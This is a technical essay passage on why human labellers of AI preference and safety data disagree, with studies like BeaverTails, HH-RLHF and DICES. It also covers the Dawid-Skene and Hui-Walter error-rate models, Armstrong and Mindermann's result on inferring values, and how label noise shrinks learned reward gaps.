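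The opposite worry is that perspectivism excuses careless work. A split of 70 to 30 could come from 100 raters with firm views, or from 40 who find the comment offensive and 60 who click at random and split evenly. In the second case nobody holds the minority view, and a model trained on the distribution would reproduce a disagreement that does not exist. The risk is real because some raters give hasty or strategic answers to earn more, as Xu and Jurgens mention in their survey.

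Perspectivists recognize the problem of telling errors from legitimate disagreement. Plank distinguishes plausible variation from errors such as lapses of attention, and calls for more theoretical work on how an error differs from a hard case. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and do not settle whether it is always possible. Sirotkina distinguishes disagreement that developers can reduce, for example by improving unclear categories or poor images, from disagreement that reflects people's identities, but adds that the two lie on a continuum and that many items involve both.

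Developers who ask for opinions also lose low agreement as a warning sign. When raters apply a written rule, low agreement means that either the raters or the rule need attention. When raters give their own views, as Röttger and colleagues point out, it may only mean that the question is subjective, so it no longer measures how well the raters are working. To tell careless labels from minority views, perspectivists therefore need the rater's own settled judgment as a target, even if they want to record the distribution of opinion in a population. Asking the same question twice would expose about half of the 60 who click at random, because they would contradict themselves. It would not expose a rater who always clicks the first option to save time, since that rater would be as consistent as Dana.

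## How often do people who label disagree with each other and with themselves?

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers judged a chatbot's answers to provocative questions, with an average of 3.34 workers per answer. They first marked each question and answer together as safe if the exchange posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 81.68% on whether an exchange was safe, 62.39% on which answer was more helpful and 60.91% on which was less harmful.

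People who answer at random also agree some of the time. If two people toss coins to choose between two answers, they agree in 50% of cases. On the safety question, 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so two workers who used the labels in that proportion without reading anything would agree about 51% of the time. The usual correction is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

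This gives about 0.63 for safety, 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. Two labelers would agree on 61% of two-way choices if everyone agreed on 22% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. They would also agree that often if opinion on every pair split 73 to 27, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for answers one point of reward apart. In the first case most of the labels carry no information, while in the second every label carries some information about a common ranking.

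The harmlessness figure is already low, and it presumably overstates how often workers agreed when they had a choice. They had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so workers who accepted the same safety labels for a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer had to rank it the same way.

Kappa can also mislead when most items get the same label. If two raters each call 95% of items harmless, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so raw agreement of 94% yields a kappa of only 0.37. The same thing happened in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), where language models labelled the structure of arguments. In genres where one label dominated, correcting for chance made the labels look less reliable, although raw agreement was highest there.

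### The 63% figure for HH-RLHF

The usual agreement figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels, is 63%. It comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 examples, not how often they agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was poor, because their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

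Bai and colleagues gave the crowdworkers no detailed rules and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. They selected workers for the quality of their conversations, without checking whether the workers agreed with anyone else. Some of the labels were wrong even by the few instructions the workers had. The workers knew to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, but they often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

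The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. We would expect this if some of the disagreement was random error, since training on tens of thousands of labels averages much of it out. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that was not trained on its raters' labels. Its 468 crowdworkers rated how well 900 chatbot answers supported the user's agency. On a chance-corrected scale, agreement between each worker and the average of the others was 0.32, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average was 0.58.

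### Newcomers, moderators and experts

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raters agreed 66% of the time on whether a text stigmatised mental illness, but only 39% of the time in a round that included a new rater. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three judged the same items, the new rater and the most lenient rater must have disagreed on at least 42% of them, even if they would have ranked the items identically from least to most stigmatising. The sample was small, but it shows how far agreement can fall merely because raters set different thresholds for what counts as stigma.

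Experienced judges also disagree, though it is harder to say how often. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 mostly political forums on Reddit, where volunteers do most of the moderating. Of these decisions, 13.54% belonged to disputed cases, in which one moderator approved something that another removed. In many of these disputes, a human was correcting a bot. For example, a keyword filter for racism removed a comment about body fat because its writer had used the word "europoor".

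Alipour and colleagues don't make clear how many disputes are between humans. They write in one place that 54% of the disputed decisions come from cases with only human moderators, and in another that only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human. Disputes between humans would make up about 7% of all decisions by the first figure and about 1% by the second. Neither percentage is comparable with the 39% disagreement on harmlessness in *BeaverTails*, where several people judged the same answers by design, because a moderator's decision becomes disputed only if a colleague happens to see it and chooses to reverse it.

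When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But they treat the last action in each case as correct by definition, and longer-serving moderators may have more authority as well as more skill.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans each read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations counted as a rating of "unsafe". The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104 people, about a third were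 "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

Researchers recruited raters of different ages, races and ethnicities to see whether safety judgments vary between groups. Agreement within groups differed, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters had the largest share who chose the most popular answer. Rankings can change like this when one group uses a single label more often, because that raises both raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance.

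The experts who write the guidelines for such raters also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. Only the experts chose "unsafe" in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. Purely random error would be unlikely to lean so far in one direction. The experts may have applied a stricter standard, or they may have noticed dangers that most raters missed. The majority rule could also contribute, because it labels a conversation "safe" even when 45 of 104 raters consider it unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed questions.

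### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagreed in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used every rater's judgments, including those on HelpSteer2 pairs that the published dataset omits because raters disagreed too much. They counted preferences as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 for the filtered data of *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

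Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, of which a pair could have several.

| Likely cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
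| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes by raters. Many of their examples are convincing. In one, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and some people will want a 356-word answer while others will want a 53-word one.

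However, none of the ten categories covers a rater who misread the question, got tired or clicked the wrong button. The closest category is errors in the answers, which some raters may have overlooked. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters. Two answers usually differ in length or format, so a disagreement caused by a careless label would often seem to have a sensible cause. The analysis shows that taste could explain most of the disagreement, but it doesn't establish how much is actually due to taste.

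### Wording, scales and order

Some of the disagreement comes from how developers ask the question. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers compared answers under two sets of instructions. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. Two people may agree that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, yet disagree about which matters more.

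Agreement also depends on the rating scale. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, took 1,000 conversations in which someone had tried to make a chatbot say something bad. The person who made each attempt and three reviewers rated its success on a five-point scale. Kappa among the four was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the same ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the person who had made the attempt. Detailed guidelines can have a larger effect, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

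Even the position of the options can influence a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist, and none of them mentioned position.

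Suppose raters who see two equally good chatbot answers choose the one on the right four times out of five. If they all see the answers in the same order, they agree 68% of the time, which is more often than the workers for *BeaverTails* agreed on either ranking. If the order is random for each rater, agreement falls to 50%. Shuffling the answers therefore makes such a dataset look less reliable, although it improves the labels by turning a systematic error into a random one.

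### Asking the same person again

If developers ask each rater only once, they can't tell whether two raters who disagree hold different views or whether either would have answered differently the next day. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often raters agree with themselves.

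They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks and label the same items again two weeks later. When judging whether a text was offensive, the workers repeated their own label 74.4% of the time and matched one another's labels 68.3% of the time. Across all four tasks, the figures were 74.2% and 66.7%, and even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their labels. An earlier study of hate speech had found self-agreement of 74.5%.

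When judging offensiveness, the workers contradicted themselves 25.6% of the time and one another 31.7% of the time. If they all had the same inclinations about each text and their answers varied only by chance, the two rates would be equal. Stable differences between people therefore account for only about six percentage points of the disagreement, and the rest could have come from raters who were unsure or inattentive.

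This split may not hold for ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues studied only 16 people and chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. They also hoped to use the two rates to tell subjective texts from ambiguous ones, but this did not work. Some workers may have changed their minds in the two weeks between rounds.

People can be far more consistent when the task is easier. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and, weeks or months apart, gave recurring phrases the same labels more than 99% of the time. That is close to a best case, because repeated, formulaic phrases are easier to label consistently.

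### The swapped answers

Wu tested how well raters know their own choices. The method comes from psychology experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose between two faces and experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When experimenters reversed people's stated moral views in a similar way, participants noticed a third to a half of the changes.

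Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, an online platform, and gave each of them 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. For each pair, participants read the conversation, saw both answers side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. Ten of the choices were each followed by a page that showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer that the participant had rejected.

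In 200 such trials, participants objected 18 times, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

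Language models sorted the justifications by content, and Wu checked the results. The justifications fitted the swapped-in answer in 21% of the trials and the answer the participant had originally chosen in 34.5%. In another 35.5%, they were too vague to fit one answer more than the other (for example, "Good response. I like it").

The experiment shows that people will often defend a choice they did not make. A written justification, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* required from its raters, is therefore weak evidence that a rater chose for the stated reason. Asking raters to confirm their labels may also fail to reveal their settled judgment. If Dana's label was recorded wrongly and a developer shows it to her, she may confirm it anyway. It would be safer to have her judge the comment again without seeing the old label.

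But people can fail to notice a swap and still have a preference. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and someone can choose an answer for a good reason and then forget its wording. The justifications that fitted the original choice suggest that many participants had a preference and remembered something of it. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so others probably noticed and kept quiet.

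Wu argues that it makes no difference whether such people noticed the swap, because a rater who notices but keeps quiet leaves the same corrupted label. In ordinary labelling, however, nobody swaps the answers, and the software records the original click. Finding out whether that click expressed a settled preference would require showing people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future research.

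In another of Wu's results, participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin tosses would have matched 50%. This still doesn't show whether anyone's preferences were unsettled, because two people with firm but different tastes would also disagree.

### From disagreement to error

Wu infers from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers that 10 to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. The agreement figure alone does not imply any particular flip rate. Suppose that every pair has one correct label. Whenever a researcher and a crowdworker disagree, one of them is wrong, so their two flip rates must add up to at least 37%. If the researchers are always right, the crowdworkers' flip rate is 37%. If both groups err equally often and independently, their flip rate f satisfies

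(1 − f)² + f² = 0.63,

which gives 24.5%, provided that they are right more often than not. For the crowdworkers' rate to be as low as 10 to 15%, the researchers would have to be wrong at least 22% of the time.

The crowdworkers' flip rate could also be higher than 37%, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. If both prefer a fluent answer and overlook a false claim in it, their labels match but are both wrong.

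If each label only has to match the rater's own settled judgment, the same disagreement may involve no errors. Raters contradicting themselves is better evidence of error in this case, but only if their judgment stayed the same between the two labels. If the labels are meant to show how opinion divides in a population, two people chosen at random would agree 63% of the time if every pair split opinion 75.5% to 24.5%, even if everyone reported their preferences perfectly.

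## Can repeated labels separate mistakes from differences in values?

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 choose answer A. It may be that everyone prefers A and 30 people clicked the wrong button, or that 70 people prefer A, 30 prefer B, and nobody made a mistake. The labels are identical in both cases. A developer who assumes the first case and corrects for error will record that everyone prefers A. If the second case is true, this correction discards the accurately reported preferences of 30 people.

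There are also cases in between. Take each person's own preference as the target, let s be the share of people who prefer A, and let f be the flip rate, the same for everyone. The share of labels that favour A is then

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f.

If this share is 0.7, then s = (0.7 − f) / (1 − 2f). A flip rate of 10% means that 75% of people prefer A, and a flip rate of 20% means that 83% do. A million more raters would measure the 70% more precisely, but all these combinations would still fit.

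Asking the same people again helps up to a point. If slips are independent and the flip rate is f, a person contradicts themselves with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 42% if everyone prefers A and zero if nobody slips. We can therefore calculate f from the rate of self-contradiction, and then s from f. The crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study contradicted themselves on 25.6% of their offensiveness labels, so their flip rate would be about 15%.

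But suppose that all 100 people want a true answer, that B contains a well-written false claim, and that 30 people believe it every time they read it. They will choose B twice, just like people whose values lead them to prefer B. Repeating the question separates momentary slips from stable tendencies, but it doesn't show whether a stable tendency reflects a mistake or a value. The standard statistical method for repeated labels treats a stable tendency as a mistake.

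### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method designed with patient records in mind, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true answer. The method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla label 1,000 texts as harmful or harmless. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that half the texts are harmful and that each rater errs equally often on harmful and harmless texts. The full model instead estimates the share of harmful texts and gives each rater a separate error rate for each kind of text. All three raters agree on 440 texts. Carla disagrees with the other two on 300, Ben on 140 and Ann on 120.

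1. Guess the true label of every text by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses. This gives error rates of 12% for Ann, 14% for Ben and 30% for Carla.
3. Use the error rates to revise the guesses, which now become probabilities. If Ann alone calls a text harmful, the chance that she is right rises from zero to 34%, because she has the best record.
4. Estimate the error rates again from the revised guesses. They are now 14%, 16% and 37%.
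5. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The estimated error rates settle at 10%, 20% and 40%. The counts in this example come from raters with exactly those rates, so the method finds the right answer without being given any correct labels. It also overturns the majority vote when Ann disagrees with both of the others, because she now has a 60% probability of being right. The procedure is an instance of the EM algorithm, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

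The method assumes that every text has one true label and that, given this label, raters make errors independently. For example, if Ben misses a harmful text, Carla is no more likely to miss it. The original version also assumes that a rater's error rate is the same for all texts with the same true label, so no harmful text is harder to recognise than another.

The first assumption matters most for judgments of value. For example, 70 of 100 raters might prefer thorough answers and 30 brief ones. On half of the pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone picks it. On the other half, raters follow their preferences, and no one makes a mistake on any pair. The model will treat the choice of the 70 as the truth on every pair, so it will estimate a 50% error rate for each of the 30, the same as for random guessing. Their labels then have no influence on the estimated truth, even for pairs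 on which everyone agrees.

### Why three raters are enough

It may seem suspicious that anyone can learn error rates from disagreement alone. In the example it takes only a little algebra. For a rater with error rate e, let q = 1 − 2e, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a coin-tosser. If errors are independent, two raters agree on a share of texts equal to

(1 + q₁q₂) / 2.

Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the texts, so the product of their q's is 0.48. Their error rates could be 10% and 20%, 2% and 25%, or about 15% each, and two raters are not enough to tell which. Adding Carla introduces one more unknown but two more products, 0.16 with Ann and 0.12 with Ben. Ann's q squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her q is 0.8 and her error rate is 10%.

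*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests can also be enough to estimate their error rates if doctors use them in two populations. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible joint results, whose shares add up to one, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, which matches the number of unknowns: a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the disease is more common in one than in the other. With three tests, a single population provides seven numbers for seven unknowns.

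Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium who had taken both tests. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Bacterial cultures had confirmed the disease in 362 sanatorium patients, and the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of those cases.

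A developer could copy this design by having two raters label a batch of ordinary forum posts and a batch of posts that users had reported. This would work only if the raters made mistakes at the same rate in both batches, which is doubtful if the harm in ordinary posts is subtler. The developer also could not check the result as Hui and Walter did, because offensiveness has no independent test comparable to a bacterial culture.

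### Shared mistakes and shared values

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Human raters often have much in common. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each mislabel 20% of texts. Ann's errors are independent of the others', but Ben and Carla always mislabel the same texts because neither of them knows certain coded slurs. Ben and Carla then agree on every text, and each of them agrees with Ann on 68%. The same algebra now gives Ben and Carla an error rate of zero and Ann one of 32%, although all three are wrong equally often.

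Torrance (1994), in a thesis that Walter supervised, found the same pattern for diagnostic tests. When some observers share mistakes, the method underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of independent observers. The method also usually overestimates how many people have the disease if fewer than half do.

Language models used as raters can also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three models decide whether the stated purposes of grants to US universities named research. All three differed from the human verdict on 3.8% of the 651 texts that people had also read, whereas independent errors would have produced 0.2%. Koomullil points out that this pooled figure does not strictly test whether errors are independent given the true label. The models could, for example, make more mistakes on research grants than on others.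 Still, the gap is large enough to make independence a poor default assumption.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption that raters' errors are independent among texts with the same true label. They let the error rates depend on features of the text, such as its length, its language or a numerical summary of its content, so errors only have to be independent among texts with the same true label and the same features. The method therefore still works if every rater does badly on long texts.

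Egami and Shin use the estimated rates to correct statistics about a whole dataset. They start from a formula that replaces each label x, which is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", with

(x − a) / (1 − a − b).

With the misclassification rates from the earlier example, a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, a text labelled "harmful" counts as 1.27 and one labelled "harmless" as −0.07. Those raters labelled 125 of 1,000 texts harmful and 875 harmless, so the corrected labels add up to 100, the true number of harmful texts. Egami and Shin combine at least three sets of labels in this way, with weights chosen so that small errors in the estimated rates largely cancel out.

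The first test of the method used simulated data about the tone of political advertisements, built so that the assumption held. When the majority vote of three labels was taken as the truth, the 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 1.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% with the correction. The second test used 1,412 real complaints about Chinese officials, labelled by three language models, and nobody knew whether the assumption held for them. The corrected intervals contained the estimate based on expert labels 86% of the time, compared with between 15% and 57% for intervals based on a single model. The method was much better than trusting one model, but its intervals were too narrow, as one would expect if the models still shared some errors.

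Researchers can partly test the assumption that raters' errors are independent. With three yes-or-no raters, the model has as many unknowns as there are numbers to explain, so it will fit almost any data. Four raters provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six that researchers can use to check for a poor fit. Egami and Shin stress that passing the test doesn't prove the assumption.

Failing the test doesn't show what the raters have in common, either. For example, two of the 30 raters who like brief answers both depart from the estimated truth on the same 50% of pairs, whereas independent errors at that rate would coincide on only 25%. Enough data would make this overlap obvious, but two raters with a shared blind spot would produce the same pattern. Egami and Shin suggest grouping raters who may share errors, such as models from the same company, and assuming independence only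 between groups. A developer could group people by taste instead and get a better fit, but the model would still estimate a single truth and treat the other groups' tastes as error.

### Raters who check their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had raters explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations made sense. This provided evidence that ordinary repeated labels lack. The task was natural language inference, in which a rater assumes that one statement is true and decides whether a second is then true, false or neither.

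Four raters labeled 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. They could choose more than one label per item, and they gave 1,933 labels in all, each with a one-sentence explanation. At least a month later, each rater judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

In one item, the text says that newspaper "preprints" (advertising inserts) might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and raters judged whether they can cost as much as $5. One rater answered "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. In the second round, this rater rejected that explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. The label is a mistake by the rater's own standard but not by that of most of the others. Weber-Genzel and colleagues use the rater's own standard and count a label as an error if nobody who gave it for that item still stands by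 their explanation.

The raters stood by 89% of their explanations. When each label is counted only once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Removing them raised the agreement coefficient from 0.35 to 0.50, and the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each. Much of the disagreement therefore came from mistakes that the raters themselves took back, but much of it remained after those mistakes were removed.

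This check is more demanding than a second look because the raters also read their colleagues' reasons, which probably exposed mistakes they would otherwise have missed. But a rater who sees three explanations for "neither" and only their own for "false" may give in without being persuaded.

### A test for one truth or several

Chew and colleagues fitted three models to these data to ask whether the four raters shared one truth or each had their own. In the first, the correct label for an item is the one whose explanations the raters accepted most often, and any other label is an error. In the second, a label is an error if the rater who gave it later rejected its explanation. The third predicts whether a given rater will accept a given explanation, whoever wrote it. The table shows the variance each source contributes, on the log-odds scale.

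| Source of variation | Error against a shared truth | Error against the rater's own truth | Acceptance of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Rater who gave the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Rater who judged it | – | – | 1.16 |
| Pairing of the two raters | – | – | 0.23 |
| Way of scoring the error | 0.05 | – | – |

Errors depended mainly on the item under a shared truth, but almost entirely on the rater under individual truths. In the second case, some people took back far more of their labels than others, and which item they were looking at made little difference.

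Ambiguity also had opposite effects under the two assumptions. Assuming a shared truth, the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items, which raises the probability for a typical item from about 6% to 35%. Assuming individual truths, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues infer that raters found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. They conclude that individual truths describe the data better than a shared one.

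The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Chew and colleagues counted an item as ambiguous if a rater had accepted explanations for more than one label. By definition, then, every ambiguous item has at least one label that differs from the consensus, which counts as an error if we assume a shared truth. The definition also selects items on which raters were more willing to accept explanations, probably including their own. Both effects of ambiguity therefore follow at least partly from its definition. The researchers themselves say that the variable describes where disagreement clusters and does not show that ambiguity causes errors.

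The third model does not clearly favour individual truths either. Chew and colleagues had proposed that, if raters have their own truths, the variances for the rater who gave the label and for the pairing should be much larger than the variance for the item, but they were much smaller. The largest component is the variance for the rater who judges, which could simply mean that some raters are stricter than others about what makes sense. The pairing component does show that particular raters accept each other's reasoning more readily. However, four of the 16 pairings are raters judging themselves, so a tendency to approve of one's own work would also increase this component.

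Chew and colleagues call their result evidence for differing interpretations but not proof. With only four raters, the components are hard to separate. Two raters may also accept each other's explanations because they had the same training or use the same faulty shortcut, such as looking for words that occur in both statements.

They also studied only one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is not a judgment of value. Raters can usually settle that kind of question by discussion, and a rater who has overlooked a word will often admit it. But someone who finds a joke about immigrants harmless may read every objection and still find it harmless. The same design would show that this label is not a careless mistake, but not whether the rater has different values or a prejudice that more experience would correct.

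### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this difficulty is general. The paper describes a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour alone.

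Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this.

Suppose Dana always picks the longer of two answers. She may value length. She may value brevity and always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may value neither and pick the longer answer out of habit. Under all three explanations, she would make the same choice for every pair. Collecting more labels would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. A wrong guess about her values could also harm her. Whatever an AI system does on her behalf, it is at least half as bad as the worst thing the system could have done under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

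A simple case, discussed earlier, is that raters might get nearly everything backwards. Hui and Walter excluded this possibility, which their equations also allow, by assuming that the established test is better than chance. The Bradley-Terry model similarly excludes it for preference labels by fixing the planner in advance, which leaves only the reward to estimate.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination of planner and reward function has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd combinations are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One consists of only the behaviour and a reward function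 that is zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the person is perfectly rational by definition.

A sensible account of people's values also has to describe their biases. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details make the explanation longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. And reversing both the values and the planner adds only two minus signs to the explanation, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether Dana wants longer answers or shorter ones.

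Parts of this argument are less certain than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also only conjecture that the sensible account is always more complex than the absurd ones.

Another objection is that nobody seriously believes Dana wants short answers and keeps choosing long ones by mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often match. Armstrong and Mindermann think this shows that people share assumptions about values and rationality that don't come from observation alone. These assumptions easily rule out absurd explanations, but they help less with the cases that matter for labels. If the 30 people who chose answer B did so because it flatters the user, some developers will see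 a bias to correct and others a taste for politeness.

### Assumptions, other evidence and bounds

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and think a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as approximately rational. For example, a developer might assume that people choose better when they are informed and unhurried. The rule that a label is an error if its author later rejects it is also a normative assumption, because it gives the second judgment authority over the first. This assumption is plausible, but no number of labels could confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

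Evidence about how people reach their decisions may also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, although her values are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, provided the names in the code are accurate.

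Developers cannot directly inspect how a human rater makes choices. They can ask for explanations, but what people say about their choices is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it as well. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, people gave reasons for choices they had not made. Explanations are useful if developers assume they are mostly sincere and accurate, but this is another assumption about the planner.

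A more cautious response is to work out a range instead of a single answer, which statisticians call partial identification. Egami and Shin describe one such approach, by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026). It allows the errors of several language models to depend on each other in any way, and uses outside information, such as limits on each model's accuracy, to calculate bounds on how common the true label is.

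In the example of 100 labels at the start of this section, between 70% and 75% of people prefer A if the flip rate is the same for everyone and is at most 10%. If people who prefer A and people who prefer B can have different flip rates, each at most 10%, the range widens to between 67% and 78%. Either way, more than a fifth of people prefer B, so recording a unanimous preference for A would be wrong.

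The bounds are only as reliable as the 10% limit. Asking people the same question again can support a limit on momentary slips. But if a person falls for the same falsehood every time, the developer needs another way to establish that the answer is false, and has to assume that the person would care that it is false.

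## What do wrong labels do to a learned reward?

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and each preference label has a 20% chance of recording the opposite of what the person preferred. With p for the share of people who prefer A and e for the flip rate, the earlier formula for the share of labels that favour A becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e,

which here is 74%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two reward scores equals the log-odds of the preference, so the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The table shows the effect of the same flip rate on other pairs.

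| People who prefer A | Labels for A | True gap | Fitted gap | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 41% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 52% |
| 99.9% | 79.9% | 6.91 | 1.38 | 80% |

The better answer still scores higher in every row, and will as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. But larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion. With this flip rate, no answer can be preferred in more than 80% of the labels, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39.

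The size of the gaps matters because of how developers use the reward. They usually penalise the chat model for moving away from its starting point, with a number λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the ideal result of such training, which in simplified notation is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ).

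With λ = 1, the true gap of 2.20 would make A nine times as likely relative to B as it was before training, while the fitted gap of 1.05 makes it only 2.8 times as likely. Developers can't correct every gap by lowering λ, because wrong labels shrink large gaps by a larger share than small ones. A λ small enough to restore the strong preferences would exaggerate the weak ones.

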